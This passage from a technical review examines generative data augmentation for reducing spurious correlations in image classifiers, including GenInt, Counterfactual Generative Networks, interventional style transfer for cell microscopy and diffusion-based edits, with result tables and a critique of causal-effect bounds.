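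The generator's range is probably smallest where an intervention is most needed to remove a spurious correlation, because the more closely a feature goes with a class in the photographs, the fewer examples the generator has of the class without it. Jahanian and colleagues got larger changes by retraining the generator on edited copies of its training images, but then whoever edits the images has to supply the missing variety.

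A direction can also change more than one feature of an image. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier tends to put it on an open road, and that turning a dog's head often opens its mouth. A shift towards blue can produce a winter scene for one class and a night scene for another. When a classifier is trained on such images, its training data still pairs sporty cars with open roads, as the original photographs did.

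### Carrying the changes over to photographs

Mao and colleagues first tried to steer photographs directly, by searching for the noise that would make BigGAN reproduce each one, but the results were poor because the reproductions lost too much of the original. They then used *neural style transfer*, which adjusts an image's pixels until, as measured by a pretrained network, it has the layout of one picture and the colours and textures of another. The photograph supplies the layout and a steered BigGAN image supplies the style. In one example, style transfer from a generated bagel on a whitened background whitens the background of a photographed hook.

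This step applies the bagel's style to a hook, so it mixes the surroundings of different classes, which steering within a class does not do. It cannot change the viewpoint, although changing the viewpoint was a main reason for using a generator. It also works on the whole picture, so it may change the object's own texture.

The classifier φ then trains on three sets of images at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(\phi(X),\,Y\big) + \lambda_1\,\ell\big(\phi(X_{\text{int}}),\,Y'\big) + \lambda_2\,\ell\big(\phi(X_{\text{itr}}),\,Y''\big)$$

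X contains the original photographs, X_int the steered BigGAN images and X_itr the restyled photographs, each with its labels. The restyled photographs keep their original labels. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy. Mao and colleagues gave the generated images a small weight, with λ₁ between 0.02 and 0.2, and set λ₂, the weight for the restyled photographs, to 0.2 or 1. The first term keeps all the confounded photographs in the training set, so some of the original correlation remains regardless of the other two terms. They accept this because the original photographs keep the classifier accurate on ordinary pictures.

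### Ten coloured digits

In a small experiment without photographs, Mao and colleagues gave the handwritten digits 0 to 9 coloured backgrounds, with two colours for each digit. They tested classifiers on one set with the same colours and another in which colour was no longer tied to the digit. As the generator, they used a conditional variational autoencoder rather than a GAN, and steered it along two principal directions.

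The comparison includes invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for finding a predictor that is optimal in several training environments at once. Figures are percent accuracy, and random guessing gives 10%.

| Training | Original colours | Link broken |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.5 | 8.3 |
| IRM | 87.3 | 18.5 |
| Observational samples only | 59.9 | 11.3 |
| Steered samples only | 58.5 | 29.6 |

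With observational sampling, accuracy is barely better than guessing once the colours change, as expected if the samples reproduce the correlations in the training data. Steering nearly triples that accuracy. The steered generator also produced background colours that were in none of the training pictures, so it can go beyond its data, at least when the feature is as simple as a flat colour.

Almost all of the fall from 99.5% to 58.5% on the original colours comes from training on the autoencoder's images alone, since nearly as large a fall occurs with observational samples. Steering adds only about a point and a half to the fall.

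Still, 29.6% is a poor score for reading digits. A classifier that went by shape would do equally well on both test sets, but this one is twice as accurate when the colours are familiar, so it must still rely heavily on colour.

### ObjectNet

The main test was ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects taken from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet and may not be used for training. Mao and colleagues used a small network, ResNet-18, and a large one, ResNet-152, each with standard augmentation (random crops and flips) and again with extra augmentation (rotations and colour changes). Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, and Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs repainted in the style of paintings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

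| | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, extra | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.5 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 37.4 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 18.4 | 22.8 | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Mixup | 19.1 | 24.1 | 34.3 | 38.6 |
| Observational BigGAN samples | 20.6 | 23.7 | 33.2 | 36.4 |
| GenInt, steered images | 22.1 | 25.7 | 34.5 | 39.2 |
| GenInt with style transfer | 22.3 | 27.0 | 34.7 | 39.4 |

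Mao and colleagues report a gain of over nine points on ObjectNet, from 30.0% to 39.4%, but the higher score uses extra augmentation as well as GenInt. ERM alone reaches 37.4% with that augmentation, so GenInt adds two points. The 30.0% also appears to be a score from earlier work, since they describe their gain as one over the published benchmark.

The ResNet-152 models also differ in training time. The baseline was trained in the ordinary way, and all the others started from it and trained for 40 more *epochs*, or passes through the training data. The extra training may explain part of the increase from 30.0% in the standard column, where every rival method also improved. It is less likely to explain the two-point difference in the last column, because two rivals with the same extra training scored below the baseline there.

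The ResNet-18 results give a cleaner comparison because every model was meant to train for 90 epochs. GenInt beats ERM by 1.3 to 2.6 points, and steering adds 1.3 to 2.8 points over observational samples from the same BigGAN across the four columns. These differences are small but all favor GenInt. They also hold up when λ₁ changes. With ResNet-18 and standard augmentation, values from 0.02 to 0.2 gave between 21.7% and 22.1%. With ResNet-152, GenInt beats Mixup, which needs no generator, by less than a point.

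Most of the gain on ObjectNet comes from the restyled photographs. Without adding the steered images themselves, ResNet-18 reached 22.3% with standard augmentation and 27.0% with extra augmentation, and adding them changed each figure by less than 0.1 points. Only the steered images contain new viewpoints, because style transfer cannot change viewpoint, so new viewpoints contribute little to the gain. Mao and colleagues do not report a run with unsteered BigGAN images as the source of style, which would show how much the steering contributes to the restyled photographs.

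### Corrupted and newly collected images

ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures damaged in 15 ways, such as noise, blur and fog. Its score is an error rate relative to AlexNet, an old network whose score is set at 100, so lower is better. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set collected to resemble the original. The figures below are accuracy on its "MatchedFrequency" version.

| | ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-C, ResNet-152 | V2, ResNet-18 | V2, ResNet-152 |
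|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.2 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 67.8 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 80.8 | 64.2 | 54.1 | 65.1 |
| Observational BigGAN samples | 86.5 | 69.0 | 56.4 | 66.9 |
| GenInt, steered images | 74.7 | 61.7 | 57.9 | 67.7 |

GenInt's largest improvement by far is on ImageNet-C, at 12.5 points for ResNet-18 and 7.6 for ResNet-152, but it is harder to interpret than the improvement on ObjectNet. For ResNet-18, the error fell by more than 20 points on noise and pixelation, which have no obvious connection with backgrounds or viewpoints. It fell by only 2.5 points on fog and 3.9 on contrast, where AutoAugment did much better. Mao and colleagues take the result as evidence of causal learning, but a classifier that had only become less sensitive to fine detail would show the same pattern.

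Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose by 1.7 points for the small network and did not improve for the large one. On ImageNet itself, it rose by 1.6 points for the small network and 0.9 for the large one, so keeping the photographs in the loss prevented the collapse in accuracy on familiar data that occurred in the digit experiments.

### Separate generators for shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, avoid the problem of the equal step by choosing the background's class separately from the object's. Their Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN) has three generators, each with its own label. One draws the object's outline as a mask m, which is close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The second fills a whole image f with the object's texture, and the third draws an empty background b. A fixed formula puts them together pixel by pixel:

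$$x = m \odot f + (1-m)\odot b$$

Someone can then ask for an image with the shape of a rabbit, the texture of a cabbage and a valley as the background. With 1,000 classes there are a billion such combinations. If the three labels are drawn independently, the background's class is independent of the shape's class, even if the two were correlated in the photographs.

The difficulty is to make each generator stick to its own part. For ImageNet, all three start as copies of BigGAN, and an untouched BigGAN supplies target pictures, which the three parts together have to reproduce when they share the same label and noise. Additional losses separate them:

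- *Shape.* A pretrained network that finds the most conspicuous object turns the picture into a mask. The loss pushes each pixel towards 0 or 1 and is meant to keep the object between 10% and 90% of the image.
- *Texture.* The algorithm cuts 36 small patches from where the mask is strongest and arranges them in a grid. The generator has to match the look of the grid, which gradually replaces the background with fur or feathers.
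- *Background.* The same object-finding network looks at the picture, but now the generator has to make it find nothing. During training the object shrinks and finally disappears.

The classifier has three output layers on a shared network. Each learns to predict the class of one part, and the classifier averages their outputs to make its final prediction. Texture therefore still affects the prediction, which matters for classes that differ mainly in texture.

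Sauer and Geiger tested CGN on three versions of the handwritten digits. In the first, the digit's colour is correlated with its class. In the second, the background colour is too. In the third ("Wildlife"), striped and veined textures replace the colours. They trained the generators from scratch and used only the shape label. The figures are percent accuracy on test digits with random colours or textures. The LNTL method trains a network to discard information about colour.

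| | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Ordinary GAN samples added | 40.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8 | 67.7 | 11.3 |
| IRM, five environments | – | 78.9 | 76.8 |
| LNTL | 81.8 | 69.9 | 11.5 |
| CGN images added | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |

These scores are far above the 29.6% that Mao and colleagues reached, though the digits were coloured differently and Sauer and Geiger's classifiers also had the real images. IRM also did much better here, so its 18.5% in the other experiment is due more to that set-up than to IRM. CGN has the further advantage that its formula fits these pictures exactly, because each digit is a shape of one colour or texture on a background of another.

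On ImageNet the effect was much smaller. One test measured how often a classifier goes by shape when a picture combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. ERM went by shape 21.4% of the time, CGN's shape output 54.8%, and its texture output 16.7%, so the training steered each output towards its own feature. Overall accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

Another test pasted objects onto new backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. The difference in accuracy between the two, called the background gap, measures how much a classifier depends on the background.

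| | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| CGN images added | 83.4 | 80.1 | 3.3 |

The gap shrank by four points, but accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points. The other 2.8 came from lower accuracy when the background was helpful. A classifier that guessed at random would have no gap, so a smaller gap is a poor measure of progress by itself.

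The images look less realistic than BigGAN's. Their Inception score, which measures how recognisable and varied generated images are, is 130.2, compared with 202.9 for BigGAN. The method also assumes that each image has one object in front of a clear background. Sauer and Geiger note that this assumption fails for crowded scenes and for many medical images.

### Two attempts to reproduce the results

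Two groups repeated these experiments in 2022. Both lacked the computing power for the full ImageNet, so they used a subset of about 35,000 training images. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, got digit results mostly within five points of the originals. The exception was the Wildlife digits, where training on real and generated images together gave 62.8% instead of the original 85.7%, and generated images alone gave 81.4%.

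Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, found that the result depends on who trained the generator. With the trained generators Sauer and Geiger released, a classifier reached 97.0% on the coloured digits and 88.4% on Wildlife. When Ankit and colleagues trained the generators themselves with the published settings, it reached 69.0% and 72.9%.

Bagad and colleagues saw a likely cause in the digit masks, some of which collapsed into a black disc with a white border in many training runs and never recovered. The more masks collapsed, the worse the classifier became. Penalising mask pixels near the edge of the picture made training more reliable and raised average accuracy on coloured digits to 89.8%. Researchers can spot this failure before training a classifier by looking at one mask per class.

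The last experiment is the most discouraging for photographs. A CGN classifier was less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on all three sets of unusual images: 1.4% against 3.4% on ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong), 11.8% against 24.1% on sketches, and 17.2% against 19.2% on stylised pictures. But the CGN classifier had been fine-tuned on the small subset, and it was also much less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 56.8% against 75.6%. Fine-tuning on the subset may explain much of the difference.

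### Batch effects in cell microscopy

Both methods so far rely on a guess about which features are confounded. In laboratory work, the confounder is often recorded. Biologists photograph cells in batches, and the pictures differ slightly with the plate, the day and the reagents. If some diseases appear only in some batches, a classifier can recognise the batch and infer the disease from it.

*Out of Distribution Generalization via Interventional Style Transfer in Single-Cell Microscopy* (Pernice, Doron and colleagues, 2023) uses the batch labels to steer the generator. Its method, IST, takes two pictures, one for content and one for style. A pretrained encoder summarises the style picture by the mean and standard deviation of its features at each layer, and the generator redraws the content picture with those values. A discriminator checks whether the result looks like a real picture from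 the style picture's batch.

The main danger is that the generator invents or removes parts of cells. StarGANv2, a style-transfer network, did this when Pernice and colleagues adapted it to their images, although its output looked convincing. IST has direct connections that pass details of the original picture to the generator, and several losses that discourage changes to the content. One penalises large changes in the pixels. Another requires the generator to recover the original picture when it converts the altered one back to its first batch. A third requires the encoder to predict the same disease before and after the conversion. This third loss carries some risk, because the encoder learned from the confounded data and may use the batch to predict the disease.

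To train the classifiers, the experimenters paired random content with a random batch, which broke the link between the two. They tested the classifiers on GRID, a set of 17,030 pictures of skin cells from healthy people and patients with eight inherited diseases. The new batches came from another section of the same plate, another plate, and a complete repeat with freshly thawed cells, each more remote than the last. The table gives macro F1. The adversarial method penalises a network for features that reveal the batch.

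| | Familiar batches | New section | New plate | New repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55 | 18.8 | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| Adversarial | 73 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| StarGANv2 | 20 | 16.6 | 12.8 | 9.8 |
| IST | 60 | 58.4 | 53.5 | 36.7 |

The adversarial method was best on familiar batches but no better than ERM on new ones, so anyone choosing a method by testing on held-out pictures from the same batches would have picked the wrong one. StarGANv2 did badly even on familiar batches, probably because it had altered the cells in the pictures. On a second dataset, with 101 drugs and about 200,000 pictures of single cells, IST raised the score for a complete repeat from 4.1 to 31.4.

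These gains are much larger than GenInt's on photographs. It helps that the batches are recorded, and that a change of batch alters the look of a picture without moving anything in it. Part of the gain may also come from the way IST redraws each *test* picture in the style of a training picture before classifying it. Pernice and colleagues say that this improves the results but don't say by how much. StarGANv2 still failed when its test pictures were redrawn too, so this step is not enough if the generator damages the cells.

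### From GANs to diffusion models

These GAN results are now mainly of historical interest. Newer methods for finding and breaking spurious correlations, such as SCGS and CFKD, mostly generate images with diffusion models. GANs are still useful for changing one internal channel at a time, as Chen and colleagues did with StyleGAN in 2026.

Text-to-image diffusion models remove several of GenInt's limitations. BigGAN can generate only its 1,000 classes, and someone has to inspect each direction to learn what it changes. A text-to-image model takes the change as a written instruction, such as "a duck in a forest", and can draw on a far wider range of pictures than a single ImageNet class provides. It can also repaint part of a real photograph without changing the other pixels, so there is no need to find the noise that would generate the photograph or to resort to transferring its style.

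## Setting the strength of the intervention with a causal-effect bound

Steering a generator in short steps leaves each class near its usual surroundings, but long steps can make the object unrecognisable. Mao and colleagues chose three settings with the help of a theorem about how tightly the data constrain P(y | do(x)), the distribution of labels if someone set the picture by intervention. The settings were the *truncation* t, the number k of principal directions, and the range s of the random steps. Truncation limits the noise that BigGAN starts from, so small values give typical pictures and larger ones give more variety but less realism.

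### The natural bound

A hidden confounder u prevents the data from determining P(y | do(x)), but the data still limit it. If u were known, one could adjust for it by averaging P(y | x, u) over P(u). Splitting P(u) into P(u, x) and the remainder gives

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_u P(y,x,u) + \sum_u P(y \mid x,u)\,\big[P(u)-P(u,x)\big]$$

The first sum is P(x, y), which the data show. In the second, P(y | x, u) is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, and the brackets add up to 1 − P(x). Therefore

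$$P(x,y)\;\le\;P(y \mid do(x))\;\le\;P(x,y)+1-P(x)$$

The data show which label followed when picture x occurred, but not which label would have followed in the other cases if the picture had been x. Assuming that label would never have been y gives the lower limit, and assuming it always would have been y gives the upper limit. Mao and colleagues cite Judea Pearl for this "natural bound", which *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) traces to Robins (1989) and Manski (1990).

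In the earlier coin-flip example, the bound for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) runs from 0.5 to 1. Its endpoints are the two effects consistent with the same data, so no tighter bound exists without further assumptions.

### The bound under an intervention

Suppose the experimenters steer some nuisances and leave others, Z_U, alone. If z is their steering strategy, the theorem gives

$$P(x,y \mid z)\;\le\;P(y \mid do(x))\;\le\;P(x,y \mid z)+1-P(x \mid z)$$

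It adds that if P(x | z₁) is larger than P(x | z₂), the interval under z₁ lies inside the one under z₂. The rule is therefore to prefer the strategy with the larger P(x | z).

The interval follows from the same derivation, with the probabilities taken under z. The interval is valid only if the steering is independent of the hidden confounder, so the rule must be the same for every class. *Assumptions and Bounds in the Instrumental Variable Model* (Richardson and Robins, 2024) proves the same inequality for a cause with two possible values.

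The ranking of strategies needs a further assumption, that z carries no extra information about the label once the picture is known:

$$P(x,y \mid z) = P(y \mid x,z)\,P(x \mid z) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x \mid z)$$

If P(x | z₁) exceeds P(x | z₂) by δ, switching from z₂ to z₁ raises the lower limit by δ·P(y | x) and reduces the upper limit by δ·(1 − P(y | x)). The interval for z₁ therefore lies inside the interval for z₂.

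This assumption is doubtful in the very graph the theorem is about, where some nuisances remain untouched:

z → X ← Z_U ← C → Y

The steered and the untouched nuisances both affect the picture, so once the picture is known, each carries information about the other. For example, a picture may look blue because of a steered background or because of coastal light that nobody changed. If the strategy often adds blue, a blue picture is weaker evidence of the coast, and so of a waterbird. Hughes, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias When Estimating Average Treatment Effects Using One-sample Instrumental Variable Analysis*, show in simulations that conditioning on a common effect can bias estimates badly. The assumption does hold if every picture reveals its untouched nuisances exactly, because then they don't have to be inferred.

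Without it, a larger P(x | z) still gives a narrower interval, but that interval may not lie inside the wider one. Suppose one strategy has P(x | z) = 0.5 and P(y | x, z) = 0.5, and another has 0.4 and 0.8. Their intervals are 0.25 to 0.75 and 0.32 to 0.92. Both are valid, so the effect must lie between 0.32 and 0.75. Richardson and Robins combine values of z in this way, taking the tightest limit at each end, which is better than using only one strategy.

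### How the settings were chosen

Mao and colleagues used image similarity in place of the probability that BigGAN produces one exact photograph, which cannot be computed. For each of about 56 classes, they generated 1,000 images under a given strategy and took the 50 photographs of that class in the ImageNet validation set. They then extracted features from every image with a pretrained ResNet-18. Each photograph's score depends on how close its features are to those of the nearest generated images, and log P(x | z) summarises these scores.

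They varied one setting at a time, with 500 generated images per class:

| Setting | Range tried | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.125 to 1 | 1 |
| Number of directions | 1 to 80 | 60 |
| Step range, relative to a reference | 10% to 130% | 100% |

The chosen combination scored −5.162. Its truncation value was at the edge of the range they tried, so a larger value might have scored higher. They had set the reference for the step range by eye, pushing each direction as far as the pictures still looked realistic (from −3 to 3 for the strongest direction, and from −12 to 12 for the 40th), so the score mostly confirmed a human judgement about strength.

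To test the settings, they trained a ResNet-50 only on BigGAN images and measured its accuracy on real ImageNet photographs. The unsteered baseline follows *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019), which found that the usual measures of GAN quality do not predict how well a classifier trained on the generated images will perform.

| Training images | Truncation | Accuracy (%) |
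|---|---|---|
| Observational | 1.0 | 39.1 |
| Observational | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| Observational | 2.0 | 41.0 |
| Steered | 1.0 | 45.1 |

Steering adds 6.0 points at the same truncation and 2.4 over the best observational setting. Raising the truncation from 1.0 to 1.5 achieves 3.6 points without any steering, so more than half of the six-point gain is available just from more varied noise. (All four figures are far below the 76% that a ResNet-50 reaches with real photographs. Fine-tuned diffusion models later narrowed the difference, according to *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), but real photographs were still better.)

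### How wide the interval is for a photograph

The interval has width 1 − P(x | z), and any particular photograph is extremely improbable. Suppose better steering raises P(x | z) from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, and P(y | x) is 0.9. The interval shrinks from

0.0000009 – 0.9999999

to

0.000009 – 0.999999

A tenfold improvement leaves the effect almost completely undetermined. If the reported score of −5.162 is read as the natural logarithm of a probability, that probability is about 0.6%, which would still leave an interval covering 99.4% of the range. This 0.6% isn't really a probability, because the calculation gives each of the 1,000 generated images a probability of 1 instead of dividing a total of 1 among them.

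Mao and colleagues hope that tighter intervals for different labels will stop overlapping, so that the right label stands out. For the interval of label y₁ to lie entirely above that of y₂, the strategy would need

$$P(x \mid z)\,\big[1 + P(y_1 \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)\big] > 1$$

The bracket is at most 2, so P(x | z) would have to exceed one half. That means a strategy would have to produce the same picture more than half the time, which it can do for only one picture. The theorem can rank strategies if its independence assumption holds, but it can't identify the label of an ordinary photograph.

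Useful bounds for rare pictures require another kind of assumption. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, notes that the data do not constrain the outcome where a treatment is rarely or never observed, and gets informative bounds by limiting how fast the hidden mechanisms can vary. For images, this would mean assuming that similar pictures have similar effects on the label. The feature-similarity score already relies on something like this assumption, since it counts a nearby generated image as partial evidence about a photograph. But the analyst has to choose the limits in Zhang's method in advance, and particular values would be hard to justify for images.

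### A simpler reading: coverage

The score measures how well the generated images cover real photographs. This is useful when a generator produces too little variety, as BigGAN does, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the images are less confounded. The photographs come from ImageNet, which has the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a perfect copy of ImageNet would score very well with all of those correlations intact.

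The conflict appears in the coast and forest example if we treat each combination of bird and background as a single picture. "Waterbird on water" makes up 47.5% of the original photographs, and 25% after every background is repainted according to a coin flip. The repainting removes the confounding but widens the interval for that picture from 0.525 to 0.75. The average log score over the original photographs falls from −0.89 to −1.39. By Gibbs' inequality, no distribution has a higher average log score on a set of photographs than the distribution they came from, so the rule would select observational sampling if followed strictly with a perfect generator.

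In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images from four levels of steering, with 2,000 images per class, and found that the score and the accuracy rose together. This seems to support the causal reading, but the experiment has a confounder. As the range of the steps grew from ±5 at the weak level to ±7 and ±9, the number of random starting points per class also grew, from 50 to 500 and then 1,000, which made the images more varied for a reason unrelated to step length. The number of starting points can't explain why weak steering beat none, since each unsteered image presumably had its own. Weak steering may just have made up for a truncation of 0.5, which keeps unsteered samples alike.

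*This dataset does not exist* (2019) also points to coverage as the explanation. It makes BigGAN's samples more diverse without any causal argument, and classifiers trained on them improve. The 45.1% result is consistent with either explanation, because a classifier can score higher on ImageNet by using ImageNet's spurious correlations. Evidence that steering removes confounding has to come from shifted data such as ObjectNet, where the gain over observational samples was small.

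### The linear case

Mao and colleagues also prove a stronger result for a linear model, in which steering only some of the nuisances is enough to recover the causal effect exactly. Let the steered feature z shift X by a per unit, and let X shift Y by b per unit, while a hidden C affects both X and Y:

$$X = a z + (\text{untouched nuisances, object}), \qquad Y = bX + cC + \text{noise}$$

Regressing Y on z gives ab, because z is independent of C. Regressing X on z gives a. Dividing the first by the second gives b, the causal effect. For example, if one unit of z raises X by 2 and Y by 6, b is 3. Statisticians call z an *instrumental variable* because it shifts the cause, is independent of the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the cause.

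This supports GenInt less than it seems to, because GenInt trains a classifier on images and labels in the ordinary way and never computes the ratio. An image also has many thousands of dimensions, and one instrument can identify the effect along only one of them. If the background has no effect on the label, as GenInt assumes, an instrument that steers the background identifies an effect of zero, which doesn't show which features of the object matter.

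In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) develop the linear case with this limitation in mind. They call the settings of an augmentation "IV-like" because they may carry no information about the outcome. They prove that, for a linear model with unlimited data, an augmentation that leaves the right answer unchanged never makes ERM's estimate of the causal effect worse, and improves it only if the augmentation moves features correlated with the hidden confounding.

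In simulations by Akbar and colleagues, stronger augmentation gave better estimates. An extra loss term that treats the augmentation settings as instruments helped most at medium strengths. Strong augmentation did no harm because they built it from the true function, so it could never change the right answer. Edits made by a generator aren't guaranteed to preserve the right answer, and their strength is hard to choose because they may damage the object.

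### Affinity and diversity

Later work doesn't appear to have adopted the bound for choosing an augmentation's strength. Two measures from Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, serve the same purpose without a causal theorem. *Affinity* takes a model m trained on unaltered images and compares its accuracy A on altered and unaltered validation images. *Diversity* is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation, on the idea that more varied data are harder to fit:

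$$\text{affinity} = A(m, D'_{\text{val}}) - A(m, D_{\text{val}}), \qquad \text{diversity} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{train}}\big]$$

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 223 on ImageNet. Neither affinity nor diversity alone predicted test accuracy. At a given diversity, higher affinity was better, and at a given affinity, higher diversity was generally better. Some augmentations with an affinity below −15 points still raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than two points. When they rotated images by 60° with probabilities from 10% to 90%, an intermediate probability worked best. They also warn that maximising the training loss alone would favour augmentations that erase all information from the images.

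The two measures tend to conflict. *DivAug* (2021) reports this for ordinary augmentations and suggests that an intermediate balance may work best. *LoFT* (2025) finds that generated ImageNet pictures vary less as they become more recognisable. In text-to-image models, the *guidance scale* adjusts this trade-off by controlling how closely a picture follows its prompt. In *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025), reducing the scale from the default of 10 to 2 raised accuracy by almost ten points on the classes with the fewest photographs.

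For confounded features, though, affinity can mislead. Repainting the coast and forest pictures cuts the accuracy of a background-only model from 95% to 50%, an affinity of −45 points, even though this is the intervention needed. An edit that erased the bird and kept the background would have an affinity of zero for the same model. Affinity is informative only if the judge doesn't rely on the confounded feature, for instance if people label the altered pictures.

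An engineer could use such a judge to find the strength at which objects start to become unrecognisable, then train a model at each of a few weaker settings and compare their label accuracy in an environment left out of training. This requires several training runs, which the bound was meant to avoid, but it directly tests whether the model relies on the confounded feature.

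## Editing backgrounds, styles and objects with text-to-image models

A text-to-image diffusion model is a network that removes noise from pictures. During training, a program takes a captioned picture z₀, mixes random noise ε into it, and has the network ε_θ predict that noise from the noisy picture z_t and the caption c:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\rVert^2$$

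The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise gets stronger. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a prompt in place of the caption. To edit a photograph, it adds enough noise to hide the details but not the rough layout, then removes the noise, guided by a prompt that describes the desired result. Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most of the experiments below, works on a compressed version of each picture. A separate network, the autoencoder, converts between this version and pixels.

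Text-to-image models can make changes that nobody can write as a formula on pixels. A few lines of code can rotate an image or shift its hue, but they can't turn a cartoon cat into a photographed one, because the cartoon doesn't contain the fur, the lighting or the room. A model given the prompt "a photo of a cat" fills in these details. If a program takes the class in the prompt from the label and picks the setting at random, the setting is independent of the label. Anything the prompt leaves out still follows the generator's training data, as in observational sampling. For example, "a duck in a forest" specifies the place but not the season, and the picture may well include a pond.

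### Prompted edits against older augmentations

*Not Just Pretty Pictures* (Yuan, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) tested such prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on two tasks. In the first, *single-domain generalisation*, a classifier trains on one environment, such as photographs, and then labels pictures from others, such as paintings and sketches. The second is to reduce a classifier's reliance on a known spurious feature.

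They made three to five altered versions of every training picture in advance. In each pass through the data, ERM then used the original together with one altered version, picked at random. Their main editing method was SDEdit, the add-noise-then-remove-it procedure described above, at a strength of 0.75 on a scale where 1 erases the original completely. They tried four ways of writing the prompts:

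- *Minimal*: only the style and the class, as in "a sketch of an elephant".
- *Handwritten*: one to eight templates per style, from a person who had read the dataset's description but not looked at the test pictures.
- *Language model, conservative*: a small language model turns the style and class into its most probable sentences.
- *Language model, varied*: the same model samples more diverse sentences.

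The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50, averaged over every choice of training environment. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects, NICO++ has 60 classes in settings such as grass, water and autumn, and DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles, including doodles. PixMix, which blends pictures with fractal patterns, had the highest average among ten older augmentation and training methods.

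| | PACS | Office-Home | NICO++ | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.0 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 25.3 | 54.8 |
| PixMix | 67.1 | 61.4 | 69.5 | 25.5 | 55.9 |
| SDEdit, minimal | 76.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 31.9 | 61.0 |
| SDEdit, handwritten | 77.9 | 63.3 | 72.0 | 31.8 | 61.2 |
| SDEdit, conservative | 76.4 | 63.4 | 73.7 | 31.4 | 61.2 |
| SDEdit, varied | 75.7 | 63.1 | 73.6 | 30.9 | 60.8 |

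The wording of the prompts hardly affects the average. The language model helped on NICO++, probably because a setting called "dim" needs elaboration. On Office-Home it sometimes treated the style as an object, turning "art" and "computer" into a scene of a man at a computer with a piece of art on it. Reading the prompts before generating images can reveal such mistakes.

SDEdit with minimal prompts also improved accuracy on PACS with a much larger network, ConvNeXt-L. It reached 84.8%, compared with 80.3% for the best older method and 69.4% for ERM. Prompted edits are less useful against blur and pixel noise. On a version of CIFAR-10 with this kind of damage, SDEdit raised accuracy from 73.6% to 75.1%, while PixMix reached 78.6%.

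### Withholding the test style

Stable Diffusion's training data surely includes sketches, cartoons and paintings, so the prompts may simply have supplied pictures like the test set. To check, Yuan and colleagues repeated the PACS experiment without ever prompting for the style they were about to test. Average accuracy was 76.0%, against 76.4% with all styles, and they conclude that precise knowledge of the test environment is unnecessary. The results for each training environment are less uniform:

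| Trained on | Best older method | SDEdit, test style withheld | SDEdit, all styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 79.6 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| Photographs | 58.4 | 57.5 | 62.9 |
| Sketches | 59.8 | 80.6 | 73.8 |
| Cartoons | 83.2 | 84.8 | 86.3 |

Withholding the style lowered the score of the classifier trained on photographs by 5.4 points, leaving it slightly below the best older method. It raised the score of the classifier trained on sketches by 6.8 points, which almost cancels the losses elsewhere. If the sketch classifier is excluded, withholding the style lowers the average from 77.3% to 74.5%. On NICO++, the difference was only 0.2 points. Prompts for other styles clearly help, but an engineer who knows roughly what the new environment looks like should still describe it.

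### Editing a picture or generating from text alone

SDEdit starts from a training picture, which limits how much the result can differ from that picture. Yuan and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. *Text alone* starts from pure noise and does not use the training picture. *ControlNet* extracts the edges of the training picture and makes the generator follow them, so the outlines stay while colours and textures change. *InstructPix2Pix* edits the picture according to an instruction such as "turn it into a painting", and was trained on examples of pictures before and after an edit. They also tried *retrieval*, which uses the same prompt to search Stable Diffusion's training collection for real pictures. All rows except InstructPix2Pix use the minimal prompts.

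| | PACS | Office-Home | NICO++ | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 83.7 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 40.8 | 65.9 |
| Retrieval | 82.9 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 31.1 | 63.6 |
| SDEdit | 76.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 31.9 | 61.0 |
| ControlNet | 74.5 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 30.0 | 60.4 |
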